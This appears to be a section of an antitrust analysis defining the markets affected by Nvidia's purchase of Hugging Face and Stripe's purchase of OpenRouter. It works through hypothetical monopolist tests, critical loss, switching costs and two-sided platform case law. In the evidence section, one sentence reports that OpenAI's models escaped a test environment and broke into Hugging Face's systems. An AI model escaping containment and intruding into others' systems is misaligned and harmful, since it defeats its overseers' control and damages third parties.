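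The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) calls market definition an intermediate tool. The Commission uses it to identify the competitors that put immediate pressure on a firm, and considers weaker or more distant pressure later in the review. It can leave the market's exact boundary open if its conclusion would be the same under every plausible one. American agencies have less freedom because the Clayton Act refers to competition "in any line of commerce" in "any section of the country", and judges generally expect the government to prove at least one market.

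The Nvidia deal involves at least two markets. Any harm to AMD or Intel would occur in the market for AI chips, where few people doubt Nvidia's strength. But Nvidia could use Hugging Face against them only if developers would keep using the platform after it got worse, which depends on what alternatives they have. The platform's market is therefore harder to define than the chip market, and defining it matters more.

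### The hypothetical monopolist test

Economists usually look for a market's boundary with the hypothetical monopolist test, in which they assess whether a single seller of a group of products could profitably worsen its terms by a small but significant amount. For hosted inference, which customers pay for, officials start with a narrow group of products, such as the services of three specialist hosts of open models, and imagine that one firm owns all three. They suppose that this firm raises its price by 5 to 10 percent and keeps it there, while other prices stay the same. Then they estimate how many customers would leave the group. Customers who switch among the three hosts don't count, because the imaginary monopolist keeps their money.

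Suppose the three hosts together sell 1,000 units of computing at $1 each, and each unit costs 60 cents to supply. Their profit is $400. A 5 percent price rise lifts the profit on each unit from 40 to 45 cents. If sales fall by 50 units, the monopolist earns $427.50, so the rise pays and the three hosts form a market. If sales fall by 200 units, it earns only $360. The group is then too narrow, and officials add the closest substitute they had left out, perhaps the cloud firms' catalogues, and run the test again. (Critical loss analysis, a common way to do the sums, compares the expected loss of sales with the loss at which the monopolist would break even.)

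American officials use the hypothetical monopolist test only to check whether a proposed market is too narrow, according to the US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a chapter of the 2023 Merger Guidelines. A narrow market and a broader one that contains it can both pass, and the agencies can challenge a deal that harms competition in either. Nvidia therefore could not rule out a market of model hubs by showing that some developers regard GitHub as an alternative. It would have to show that so many developers would leave that even a monopolist over every hub could not profit from worsening its terms.

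The test can mislead when a firm is already powerful. A monopolist will have raised its price until any further rise would drive too many customers away, so a test at today's price makes the firm appear to face strong competition. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about du Pont's wrapping film. It matters more in the Nvidia case than in a merger between rivals, because much depends on how much power Hugging Face already has, whereas officials reviewing a merger between rivals want to know whether competition will get worse than it is now.

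The test could also make the opposite error with Hugging Face and draw the market too narrowly. A young company that has kept its prices low to attract users could profitably raise them even if it had strong rivals. This is a real possibility for Hugging Face, which Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, describes as ten years old and still only nearing profitability.

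Neither authority has to rely on the test. The European Commission says that in most cases the test serves only as a framework for interpreting other evidence. The US Department of Justice also accepts what lawyers call practical indicia, such as whether the industry treats a product as a separate business and whether it has distinct customers, distinct prices and specialised sellers. Direct proof that a firm has used market power can also be enough, even if the market's exact boundaries can't be determined.

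The American guidelines date from President Biden's term, and many lawyers expected his successor's officials to drop them. On 18 February 2025 the heads of both agencies announced that they would keep the guidelines (Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 Merger Guidelines*), though both called them "not perfect". According to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), they were still in place that October, but the new leadership was unlikely to use all the theories in them. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors (Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026), but by early December they had published no replacement for the merger guidelines. The European Commission plans to finish new merger guidelines by the end of 2026 (Law360's *'Resilience,'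 Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*), but these are separate from its 2024 Notice on market definition.

### When the price is zero

Most of what Hugging Face provides is free, so officials can't test how users would respond to a 5 percent price increase. Imagining a one-cent charge doesn't solve this problem, because people who would accept a slightly higher price often abandon a free service as soon as they have to enter a credit card. Their reaction to the first cent is therefore little guide to how they would react to a small increase in an existing price.

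Authorities therefore keep the test but apply it to terms other than price, such as quality. In its case over Google's Android system, the European Commission asked whether phone makers, users and app developers would leave Android's app stores if the quality of those stores fell by a small but significant and lasting amount. As ProMarket points out, the American guidelines of 2023 extended the price test to any "other worsening of terms", which includes poorer service, fewer features and less innovation.

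For a model hub, the simplest version of the test uses a fall in quality. Officials could suppose that every hub cut download speeds for free users by a fifth. The imaginary owner of all the hubs would save on bandwidth and might persuade some of those users to pay for a faster account.

In another version, the hubs demand data from users instead of money. They might require an account for every download and record which models each company had tried, which could reveal a good deal about its unannounced products. The European Commission lists privacy protection among the things firms compete on, so it could also count this as a loss of quality. Officials could also suppose that the hubs made downloading less convenient, for example with a daily limit or a queue for the most popular models.

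*Quality*, a commentary on the Notice by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, stresses that quality is hard to measure. A hobbyist who downloads one model a month might never notice a 20% drop in speed, while a company that starts hundreds of machines every morning would notice on the first day. The EU's General Court held in its 2022 Android judgment that the Commission need not set a precise figure for the fall in quality, so long as it is small, significant and lasting. The Commission also does not usually calculate whether the fall would be profitable. This makes the test usable but lets each side pick the fall in quality that gives the answer it wants. An authority could limit that by testing changes a hub has already made, or by asking users what they would pay to avoid them.

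Defining the market is also harder because Nvidia might make the site worse for only some of its users. If software for AMD's chips arrived later, developers with Nvidia's chips would notice nothing and have no reason to leave. The US Department of Justice allows for a market of only the targeted customers, provided the seller can treat them differently and they can't get the product through somebody else. Developers who use rival chips might meet those conditions for tuned software and technical support, but they would not for model files, which anyone can pass on.

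Hugging Face also serves several groups. Publishers and downloaders each use it because the other group does. The Commission can define one market for such a platform or a separate market for each group, depending largely on whether the groups have the same alternatives. It defined a single market for job seekers and recruiters when Microsoft bought LinkedIn, but separate markets for the two sides of Mastercard's payment system. Publishers and downloaders of models have much the same alternatives, so a single market makes sense for them. Companies that pay Hugging Face to run models can choose from a different and longer list of suppliers.

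### What users can take with them

The model files themselves are easy to move. Licences for public models normally allow copying, and a 500-gigabyte model takes a little over an hour to copy on a one-gigabit connection. Laboratories can also release models without a hub. In 2023 the French company Mistral released its first model as a BitTorrent link, and people spread it within hours.

Moving a model's files to another host is much easier than changing the addresses that point to them. Research papers, tutorials and thousands of programs refer to models by their Hugging Face addresses, as do the default settings of Transformers and similar libraries. A single developer who trusts another site can redirect these libraries to it in a minute, but a company may have to check every automated job that downloads a model, and a mistake could stop a product from working.

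When a publisher copies a model to another hub, the record of what other people have done with it does not transfer. On Hugging Face, visitors can see how many times others have downloaded a model, read their complaints about it, and find the versions they adapted from it. This helps visitors tell a sound model from a broken or malicious one. A copy on a new site starts with no downloads or discussion, even though the file is identical, so publishers have a reason to stay where they have built a reputation.

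Switching hosts takes more work for companies. They can download their private models and upload them elsewhere, but they must also recreate the permissions that control which employees can see what. A new supplier may have to pass a security review and sign a contract before anyone can use it. This work is more tedious than difficult, and a company will do it for a good enough reason, but probably not for the small fall in quality used in the test.

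Publishers can use a rival hub without leaving Hugging Face, since uploading a second copy takes little effort. Many Chinese laboratories already release their models on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Such multi-homing (the use of several competing platforms at once) makes it easier for a new hub to build a collection of models, but doesn't by itself bring visitors. If most downloaders look only at Hugging Face, a publisher that withdrew from the site would lose most of its audience, however many other hubs hosted its models.

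### The candidate markets

Officials could define the market in at least six ways. A narrow definition generally helps opponents of the deal, because it makes Hugging Face look more powerful.

| Candidate market | Who would be in it | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Public model hubs | Hugging Face, ModelScope, Kaggle, Nvidia's NGC | Opponents: Hugging Face leads, and Nvidia already owns a small rival |
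| Hubs and code hosts | The same hubs, with GitHub and GitLab | Nvidia: GitHub is large and belongs to Microsoft |
| Hosted inference for open models | Together AI, Fireworks AI, cloud firms, Hugging Face's paid hosting | Nvidia on market share; opponents if the concern is the supply of chips |
| Cloud firms' model catalogues | Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry, Google's Model Garden, with Hugging Face added | Nvidia: the cloud firms are far bigger |
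| All-in-one developer platforms | Hugging Face, and perhaps the cloud firms | Either side, depending on who qualifies |
| All access to AI models | Everyone above, with OpenAI, Anthropic and other sellers of closed models | Nvidia, by a long way |

#### Hubs and code hosts

If Hugging Face alone became worse, a developer could get a well-known model from ModelScope, Kaggle or the laboratory's own site. The test, however, concerns a decline in quality at every hub at once. People who knew which model they wanted could still find it, but those who wanted to compare models or publish an unknown one would have few alternatives. Defining the market as public hubs therefore seems sound for finding and publishing models, but weaker for storing files.

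The Justice Department may be considering a market for the distribution of models. According to Stan, its officials have asked if the purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI". But asking that question is far from proposing a market definition that the government would have to defend in court. Nvidia's announcement of the deal also called Hugging Face a home for "the open model developer community". Government lawyers could quote this as evidence that the industry sees hubs as a separate business, and Nvidia would reply that it was only complimenting Hugging Face in a blog post.

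GitHub is the most obvious addition to the market. Millions of developers already have accounts there, and it offers discussion, version history and private storage. But GitHub rejects ordinary files of more than 100 megabytes and limits each file attached to a software release to 2 gigabytes, so a publisher would have to split a very large model into hundreds of pieces. Nvidia releases models, tools and datasets on both GitHub and Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *Open innovation is the foundation of AI progress*. Developers commonly keep code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face, however, so a publisher's use of both sites doesn't show that it could substitute one for the other.

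GitHub could raise its file-size limits, but American officials would still leave it out when defining the market, because their guidelines define markets only by what customers would do and consider other suppliers' responses later. The European Commission sometimes includes firms that could switch production, but only if most suppliers could do so quickly and at insignificant cost. Hosting files of several hundred gigabytes for free would be expensive even for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The Commission looked at code hosting when Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, but its past definitions do not bind it, and model hubs hardly mattered then.

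#### Paid hosting and cloud catalogues

The price test works normally for hosted inference. If Hugging Face raised its hosting prices by 5 percent, a customer could run the same open model at Together AI or Fireworks AI, often after changing a few lines of code. Hugging Face's hosting business is therefore clearly too narrow to be a market on its own.

It is less certain what customers would do if every host of open models charged 5 percent more. A large company could rent chips and run the model itself, while a small one might lack the engineers to do so. Routers have unusually good evidence of how customers respond to price changes. OpenRouter's customers see rival hosts' prices side by side, and its records show where their requests went after a price changed. An authority could use these records to estimate how many customers moved to another host and how many stopped using open models.

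Nvidia may compete in this market as well as supply it. Nolan reports that the company scaled back its cloud business about a year before the deal. Buying Hugging Face would bring it back into cloud computing and could let it use spare capacity that it has guaranteed for customers. If Nvidia's documents show such a plan, officials should count Nvidia itself as a host.

The cloud firms' catalogues compete with Hugging Face for some customers. A company that already buys open models through Amazon's Bedrock might hardly notice if Hugging Face got worse. But an independent researcher can't simply upload a new model to Bedrock for others to find, and the cloud firms select the models in their catalogues, which have far fewer entries than Hugging Face's 3 million. Some catalogues also depend on Hugging Face. Microsoft's includes a large collection of models from Hugging Face, and that collection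 would suffer if Hugging Face did. The catalogues belong in the market for hosted inference, where customers pay to have a model run, because they are poor substitutes for a place to publish models.

#### The wider definitions

Nvidia's lawyers, or their opponents, could argue that Hugging Face's services form a single package and belong in one market. Nvidia has said that more than 200,000 companies use the site to "discover, evaluate, customize and deploy AI". The Commission would ask whether customers would buy the services separately if the package got worse. Most companies already seem to do this. If all of Hugging Face's revenue came from those 200,000 companies, they would pay an average of $750 a year, much less than it costs to run a large model around the clock, so most of them must be finding models on Hugging Face and running them somewhere else.

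The Commission is more willing to treat a main product and its add-ons as one market when few firms specialise in the add-on, as with a machine that only its maker can repair. Many firms specialise in hosting, and they can all run models from Hugging Face, so this approach also suggests that hosting is a separate market.

The widest definition includes closed models. A company that wants a program to answer customers' emails may not care whether its model is open, and routers make it easy to try both kinds. But many developers use open models because they want to adapt the weights or keep confidential data on their own machines, which closed models don't allow. Price matters too. Nolan notes that Chinese open models rival leading American ones on benchmarks at a much lower cost. If a closed model costs several times as much, a 5 percent rise in the price of hosting open models will not make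 many customers switch to it.

Nvidia could reply that closed models indirectly constrain the hub through a chain of substitution, because hub users might accept a cloud catalogue and catalogue users might accept a closed model. The European Commission recognises this kind of argument but says it has generally rejected it on the facts. The argument would be difficult to make for Hugging Face, because a subscription to someone else's model doesn't help a user who wants to publish their own.

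The most defensible approach is to define two markets, one for public model hubs and one for hosted inference of open models, with cloud providers' model catalogues included in the second. Hugging Face would have a strong position in the first market and a minor one in the second. The definition is weakest at the boundary between model hubs and GitHub, because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, could shift that boundary with a single policy change.

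### ModelScope and the edges of the map

Files move quickly across borders, and developers in Milan and Chicago use the same Hugging Face, which suggests a worldwide market that excludes mainland China. Developers there have not been able to open Hugging Face directly since 2023, so they use ModelScope or unofficial mirror sites. In the Android case, the European Commission similarly defined the market for app stores as worldwide except China, because regulation there limited Google's activities.

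When officials define a market by the location of its customers, they count every supplier that serves those customers. A market that excludes China would therefore still include ModelScope, but only its downloads to Europe and America. Counting its downloads within China as well would understate Hugging Face's strength in the market serving a developer in Milan, who gains nothing from ModelScope's popularity in Shanghai.

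ModelScope is also the hub most likely to grow if Hugging Face gets worse, because it already has the storage and the software and carries many of the Chinese models that Western developers want. But some Western companies and public bodies would refuse to download software from a Chinese site, whatever its quality. Officials should ask customers whether they would refuse. If many would, ModelScope is a real alternative for hobbyists and many startups but not for banks or defence contractors, which might form a narrower market of their own.

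The geographic market for hosted inference may be narrower. A European hospital might have to keep patients' data in Europe, and a service that answers spoken questions would respond too slowly if its data had to cross an ocean. Such customers could choose only among hosts with servers nearby. Location hardly matters for other work, such as summarising a million old documents overnight.

### Evidence that would settle the boundary

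Outages can help officials identify which services developers use as substitutes. When Hugging Face goes down, officials can compare hourly traffic at its rivals with traffic on a normal day. A jump at ModelScope and Kaggle would support a market limited to model hubs, while a jump at GitHub would support a wider one. If traffic didn't change, the result would be ambiguous, because developers may have waited for the site to return or used copies already on their machines. Longer outages are therefore more useful. The European Commission also warns that customers may respond differently to a complete loss of service than to a slight decline, so even a large jump would not prove that they would leave over slower downloads.

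Something closer to a fall in quality happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Nolan recounts. The site kept its features, but companies had a new reason to doubt its security, and the cause was unrelated to the merger. Officials could check how many companies moved their private models in the following weeks and where they took them. If very few did, that would be good evidence that customers are strongly tied to the site, unless they believed that Hugging Face had fixed the problem or that its rivals were no safer.

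Competition authorities could use Hugging Face's download logs to distinguish its role in storing and delivering models from its role in helping people choose them. Some requests come from people who searched the site and compared several models. Others come from programs that request a model by its exact name each time a machine starts. If nearly all the traffic is automatic, a rival could in principle serve it after a change of settings, and the hub's power would come mostly from being the default. If many people choose models while browsing the site, its search page and rankings are much harder to replace.

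Interviews can provide explanations that are missing from the logs, but officials have to allow for the interviewees' interests. AMD has reason to exaggerate Hugging Face's importance, and a cloud firm that needs Nvidia's next chips has reason to keep quiet. The Commission prefers questions about recent decisions to hypothetical ones, so it would do better to ask a company when and why it last moved a model to another site than whether it would move if downloads slowed by a fifth.

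Authorities give the most weight to documents that managers wrote before anyone had thought of a merger review. Hugging Face's staff will have recorded which rivals they watched and which customers they lost to those rivals. In 2025 the company turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. The papers behind that decision may show whether its managers expected publishers and customers to leave if the site no longer seemed neutral, and where they thought those users would go.

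## Defining the market for API routing

OpenRouter charges for most of what it does, so officials can define its market with the usual test of a hypothetical price rise, which they can't do for Hugging Face's free hub. But OpenRouter's charge is a small fee on top of a much larger payment that goes to someone else. Officials could treat either the fee or the whole bill as the price, and that choice can change whether they conclude that routing is a market of its own or a feature of cloud computing and developer software.

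No authority has published a view on how to define the market for API routing. Stripe notified the German competition authority of its purchase on 9 September 2026, and a copy of the register entry, *Laufende Fusionskontrollverfahren* (2026), lists the product market as online identity verification. Stripe sells such a service, but the phrase doesn't describe routing. It is a label for a new filing, not a finding about the market. The authority had presumably cleared the deal by November, since Stripe needed its clearance before closing.

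### What customers could use instead

The simplest alternative to a router is a contract with the model's maker. OpenRouter passes on the maker's list price, so a customer who buys direct pays the same for the model and avoids OpenRouter's fee. Many companies would lose little by doing this because they rely mainly on one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that, among companies buying models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest sent over 90 percent of their work to one.

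Direct contracts are a worse substitute for API routing when a company uses six laboratories, because it would need six accounts and six sets of code. Such companies may be getting more common. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11 percent of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. It concludes that companies rarely replace one laboratory with another and tend to add laboratories instead.

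A cloud catalogue lets a customer buy models from several laboratories on one bill, often under a contract that the customer's lawyers have already approved. But Demirer and colleagues found in late 2025 that most closed models had a single host, and that Google's Gemini models were available only from Google. A customer who wants both Gemini and a model that Google doesn't carry needs a second supplier or a router.

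Other software firms sell gateways, which manage a company's requests to many models. Sacra's investor research, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, describes routing as a standard feature at Vercel (web hosting), Cursor (coding), Databricks (data storage and analysis), Ramp and Kong (API management for large companies). TrueFoundry advertises a gateway with access controls and audit logs that can be installed in the customer's own cloud account and adds no mark-up to model prices. Some gateways only direct traffic, so the customer must still contract with each laboratory or host.

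OpenRouter offers a similar service to customers who bring their own keys, the passwords that identify their accounts with hosts. It charges nothing for the first $25,000 of model use each month and 5 percent above that. Competition from gateways is one likely reason for the generous allowance, though OpenRouter may also hope these customers will later buy models through it.

A free gateway such as LiteLLM avoids OpenRouter's fee, but somebody has to install it, update it and fix it, even at night. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) lists LiteLLM among OpenRouter's largest customers. Developers evidently put LiteLLM in front of OpenRouter, so officials shouldn't assume that every LiteLLM user avoids the fee.

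### A new address and a new key

A program that calls a model needs a web address, a key, and the model's name. OpenRouter uses the same request format as OpenAI and calls itself a drop-in replacement, so a developer can often move a program from OpenAI to OpenRouter by changing those three items. Switching to another router that uses the format is just as easy. The developer should still test the program, because routers may name models or handle features such as tool use differently.

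Customers can also multi-home by keeping accounts with two routers and sending requests to whichever is cheaper or still working. Listing a model on several hubs is of limited use to its publisher if visitors look at only one hub. Software chooses between routers, however, so a second router can win traffic as soon as the customer adds it to the program. A company can use twenty models and still depend on one router for all of them, so using many models is not the same as multi-homing across routers.

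Leaving OpenRouter takes more than changing a few lines of code. OpenRouter gives companies one bill for every model and, on paid plans, lets them set budgets. A company that returned to direct contracts would have to reconcile bills from every host and write its own fallback, the code that sends a request to another host when the first fails. Usage history is easier to move because customers can export their logs, but future records from another system may not be comparable.

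Prepayment also makes switching slightly harder. Customers buy credits in advance, can request a refund only within 24 hours, and may lose unused credits after a year. They can avoid losing money by using up their balance before leaving. Annual commitments under OpenRouter's enterprise contracts probably discourage switching more.

Officials should distinguish customers' reasons for using a router from their reasons for staying with OpenRouter. Pooled billing and fallback are reasons to use a router, but other routers can offer them, so they support defining a separate market for routing without giving OpenRouter much power in it. However, budgets and permissions that a customer has set up over a year in OpenRouter's own system also make rival routers less attractive.

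### Critical loss

For routing, the hypothetical monopolist test turns on the critical loss, the share of business that the owner of every router could lose before a price rise stopped paying. If X is the price rise and M is the profit margin, both as shares of the original price, the formula is:

L = X / (X + M)

The formula comes from setting profit before the price rise equal to profit after it. Each unit sold earns M before the rise and M + X afterwards, but only a share 1 − L of sales remains. Solving (1 − L)(M + X) = M for L gives L = X/(M + X).

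OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists a standard fee of 5.5 percent on credit purchases, so $100 of model use costs $105.50. Suppose that the imaginary monopolist charges the same fee and keeps 60 percent of it, or $3.30, after paying the costs that vary with sales.

If the routing service raises its fee by 5 percent, the customer pays about 28 cents more, which is 0.26 percent of the bill. At a 60 percent margin, the critical loss is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 7.7 percent, so the increase is unprofitable if the service loses more than that share of its business.

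If it instead raises the whole bill by 5 percent, the customer pays $5.28 more. The hosts' prices haven't changed, so the router keeps the whole increase and its fee nearly doubles, to $10.78. X is now 96 percent of the original fee, and the critical loss is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.60), or about 62 percent.

| Margin on the fee | Critical loss, 5 percent rise in the fee | Critical loss, 5 percent rise in the whole bill |
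|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 11.1 percent | 71 percent |
| 60 percent | 7.7 percent | 62 percent |
| 80 percent | 5.9 percent | 55 percent |

The 60 percent margin is an assumption. At Stripe's standard American card rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, card processing alone would take $3.36 of the $5.50 fee, leaving a margin of about 39 percent, though OpenRouter may have negotiated a better rate. But the margin matters much less than the choice of price.

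The higher threshold does not automatically make routing a market, because customers would also react more strongly to an increase of $5.28 than to one of 28 cents. If a fifth of the business would leave over any visible increase, and the rest would stay even if the fee doubled, routing would fail the test on the fee but pass it on the whole bill. If nobody would leave over 28 cents, but customers with two-thirds of the spending would install LiteLLM if the fee doubled, the results would be reversed. Both patterns are believable, so a lawyer who can choose which price to test can often determine whether routing counts as a market.

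The fee is a better base for the price increase than the whole bill. The American agencies' 2010 merger guidelines, since replaced, gave the example of two oil pipelines and applied the increase to the charge for moving the oil, because the pipelines contributed transport. OpenRouter likewise contributes routing, and it states its fee separately from the model's price. Stripe could answer that customers budget for the whole bill and that a test based on 28 cents measures very little. That is a reason to test fee increases of several sizes, including a near doubling, but to describe the near doubling as a 96 percent rise in the price of routing.

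The revenue lost after a fee increase also depends on which customers leave. A customer who spends $1,000 a month on models would pay about $53 more if the fee doubled, probably less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. At $1 million a month, the increase is about $53,000, enough to pay several engineers to run a gateway. Officials count lost spending rather than lost accounts, so a few large departures could make the increase unprofitable. But OpenRouter negotiates enterprise prices by contract, so it could give large customers discounts and raise the fee for everyone else. Smaller customers might then form a separate market.

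Economists can also use the margin to estimate how much business OpenRouter would lose by raising its fee. This method assumes that OpenRouter has set its fee to earn as much profit as possible, which makes the argument weak here, because a startup that wants to grow may keep its fee well below that level. If the fee does maximize profit, a 60 percent margin implies that a 5 percent rise would lose OpenRouter about 8.3 percent of its business, slightly more than the critical loss. Some of that business would go to other routers, which the imaginary monopolist also owns. The monopolist would profit if at least 8 percent of the lost business went to those routers, which is a low threshold.

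### What the OpenRouter studies measured

OpenRouter publishes extensive traffic data, which economists have used to estimate how customers respond to price. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) had better access than most because they worked for OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz. For *State of AI*, they analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, without seeing the text of the requests. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use.

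Officials can't use that figure to predict what would happen if a model's price rose, because expensive models are often better, and their quality attracts customers who would otherwise be put off by the price. The study's figures on retention help explain the weak response to price. Of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40 percent were still using the same model in the fifth month, a much higher share than among those who started later. The first users may have found a model that suited their work and seen no reason to switch.

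Demirer and colleagues controlled for quality by comparing hosts of the same open model on the same day. In 32,539 daily observations, a host whose price was 1 percent higher handled about 1.1 percent fewer tokens. They warn that part of this response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than customers' own choices, because many customers let the software pick the host and it takes price into account.

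*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, compared open models with closed ones over 27 weeks. When one product's price changed, demand moved about 15 times more strongly to products of the same kind, open or closed, than to products of the other kind. The ratio is uncertain (95 percent interval 10 to 49), but even the lower end supports treating the hosting of open models as a separate market from closed models. The posted prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk grouped models by maker and tier. A group's average price could therefore change just because customers switched to a cheaper model within it.

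Fradkin's earlier study found that some new models mainly took use from existing models, while others brought in new demand. In his later work with Demirer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor almost token for token and barely affected other companies' models, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use. Fradkin also found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. The companies on Azure mostly didn't, which is a good reason not to generalise from OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and app developers, and people who like to switch models have more reason to use a router.

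The more serious limitation is that these studies of OpenRouter data measure choices among models and hosts on the platform, while officials want to know how many customers would leave routers altogether. If a company's tokens disappear from OpenRouter's data, the data cannot show whether it moved to a direct contract or went out of business. Lisk therefore had to assume how much demand lay outside OpenRouter, which is close to what an authority would be trying to find out. If half of the market was outside, a 1 percent price rise reduced use by 0.78 percent on average; if a third was outside, it reduced use by 1.10 percent.

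OpenRouter's internal records could provide better evidence, because the company has already changed its fee once. OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025) announced a new schedule in June 2025. The fee on a $1,000 purchase rose from $52.98 to $55.00, or 3.8 percent, not far from the increase officials usually test. The fee fell by 2 percent on a $100 purchase and by 17 percent on a $25 purchase. Officials could compare how much habitual $1,000 buyers and $100 buyers spent over the following months. They would have to allow for customers who changed the size of their orders to pay less. They would also need to ask customers who left where they went, since moves to another router don't count as leaving the market.

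It would also be useful to know how much of OpenRouter's traffic comes from customers who use their own keys. These customers already have accounts with hosts and could bypass OpenRouter within hours. If they account for most of the traffic, a market definition limited to routers is harder to defend.

### Is a router like a credit card?

An American court would have to consider the Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). American Express charged merchants higher fees than its rivals did, and its contracts barred merchants from steering customers towards cards with lower merchant fees. The federal government and several states sued. The trial judge defined one market for services to merchants and another for services to cardholders, and found that the contracts had raised merchants' fees.

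Five of the nine justices held that card transactions formed a single market. A card network cannot sell a transaction to a shop without also selling it to a cardholder, and each group values the network more when the other is larger. Higher fees for shops were therefore not enough to prove harm, since they might pay for better rewards for cardholders. The plaintiffs had to show that the contracts had raised the combined price above the competitive level, reduced the number of transactions, or otherwise stifled competition. The court did not require the same approach for platforms where the effects between the two groups are weak. A newspaper, for example, serves readers and advertisers, but most readers don't care how many advertisements it carries.

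The majority also wrote that only a two-sided platform can compete with another for transactions. A federal judge applied that statement in April 2020 to Sabre's attempt to buy Farelogix. Sabre connects airlines with travel agents, and Farelogix's software helped airlines sell to agents directly. The judge found that the two competed in "real-world economic reality", as the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) quoted the ruling on appeal, but held that they did not compete in law because only Sabre served both sides. The American Antitrust Institute (2020) asked where the companies did compete, if not in any relevant market. The firms dropped the deal after the British authority prohibited it, and the appeals court vacated the American ruling. The ruling is therefore not a precedent, though other judges may still adopt its reasoning.

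OpenRouter resembles a card network in several ways. It can complete a request only if it has both a customer and a host, and it measures its business in tokens that pass between them. Hosts gain from having more customers, who in turn gain from having more hosts because competition lowers prices and they have alternatives when one fails. Justia's *US Airways, Inc. v. Sabre Holdings Corp* (2019) summarises an appeals court decision that treated Sabre's booking system as a transaction platform. Like Sabre's system, a router connects buyers with sellers whose services they could buy directly.

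One argument against the comparison with card networks is that OpenRouter can make a sale to one side alone. A customer pays its fee when buying credits, perhaps weeks before sending a request to any host, and OpenRouter keeps the fee even if it refunds the credits. Card networks balance merchants' fees against cardholders' rewards, but OpenRouter's published fee falls on customers and has no obvious second price to balance it. OpenRouter also looks much like a shop that buys from suppliers and resells at a small mark-up, and courts don't call a supermarket a transaction platform just because it needs suppliers. Finally, a customer who uses only one closed model gains little when twenty more hosts of open models join.

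The second argument is somewhat stronger, mainly because of the prepaid fee, but OpenRouter's contracts with hosts could change that. If hosts pay OpenRouter for traffic or give it discounts that customers don't see, it has two prices to balance after all. Competition Policy International (2020) published an article arguing that courts should decide whether a firm is a transaction platform on the facts, and that the appeals court in the US Airways case was wrong to treat it as a question of law. Deciding on the facts seems safer for a new kind of business like routing, where the contracts vary.

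If a court did call OpenRouter a transaction platform, it would help Stripe by requiring the government to consider hosts as well as customers to prove harm. But LiteLLM and other gateways that serve only customers would fall outside the market, leaving OpenRouter with a larger share. The rule would help merging companies most if OpenRouter tried to buy one of those gateways, because the two could argue, as Sabre did, that they were not competitors.

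Wilson Sonsini (2021) reported that US district courts had largely refused to extend the American Express approach beyond credit cards, with the Sabre ruling as the exception. *Market Definition and Anticompetitive Effects in Ohio v. American Express*, a Yale Law Journal article, argues that the Supreme Court's conclusion about the market is best read as a remark that does not bind later courts, because the Court's analysis of harm did not depend on that conclusion.

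### Will routing become a commodity?

*Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that OpenRouter's business could be destined to become a commodity and that this is "kind of the point". Stripe already makes money from payments and billing, so it might accept a very low profit on routing if that brought in customers for those services. Many software companies have added routing to their products, which also suggests that it is not hard to build.

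Routing fees don't yet look like commodity prices. OpenRouter's standard fee is the same as in June 2025, and it now also has a business plan at 8 percent. Tangle, a smaller router, lists a 20 percent mark-up in its *Credits & Pricing*, or none if customers bring their own keys. Part of Tangle's mark-up pays the operators who handle requests, so the two companies' fees aren't strictly comparable, but fees for identical services would normally be closer together.

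Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts the fall in OpenRouter's revenue per token at about 60 percent and attributes it to customers who moved to cheaper open models. A 5.5 percent fee brings in less money per token when the model is cheaper, so the fall alone does not show that routers are competing on price.

Sacra has also argued that OpenRouter learns from its traffic which hosts perform best, and that rivals lack this advantage. This is probably partly true, since a large router detects failures sooner and on more kinds of work. But OpenRouter displays hosts' speed and delay on its website, and rivals can send their own test requests. An authority could check how much OpenRouter's private traffic data improves routing by asking engineers to compare choices made with and without it.

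Even if routing became a commodity, it could still be a relevant market. Cement is a commodity, and authorities often review cement mergers. Calling routing a commodity would mean that rivals' services are close substitutes, which bears on OpenRouter's power within the market. Routing would stop being a separate market only if customers got it as part of another product and no longer chose it separately, as happened with spell-checkers once word processors included them.

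For now, the best market definition probably depends on the customer's size. A small developer who wants many models on one account has few close substitutes for a router, and a modest fee increase is unlikely to justify the work of replacing it. Large companies can negotiate directly with laboratories and run their own gateways, so their market should include commercial gateways, LiteLLM and direct contracts. Officials could reasonably start by separating the two groups at OpenRouter's boundary between published prices and negotiated enterprise contracts, but they would need to find out at what level of spending customers begin to build their own systems.

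The geographic market is probably worldwide for most customers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that North America accounted for 47 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, Asia for 29 percent and Europe for 21 percent, based on customers' billing addresses. Unlike Hugging Face, OpenRouter also had noticeable business from China, about 6 percent. As with hosted inference, the market may be narrower for customers who must keep their data in Europe, since it would include only routers that offer to send requests solely to hosts there, as OpenRouter does.

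## Measuring market shares and concentration

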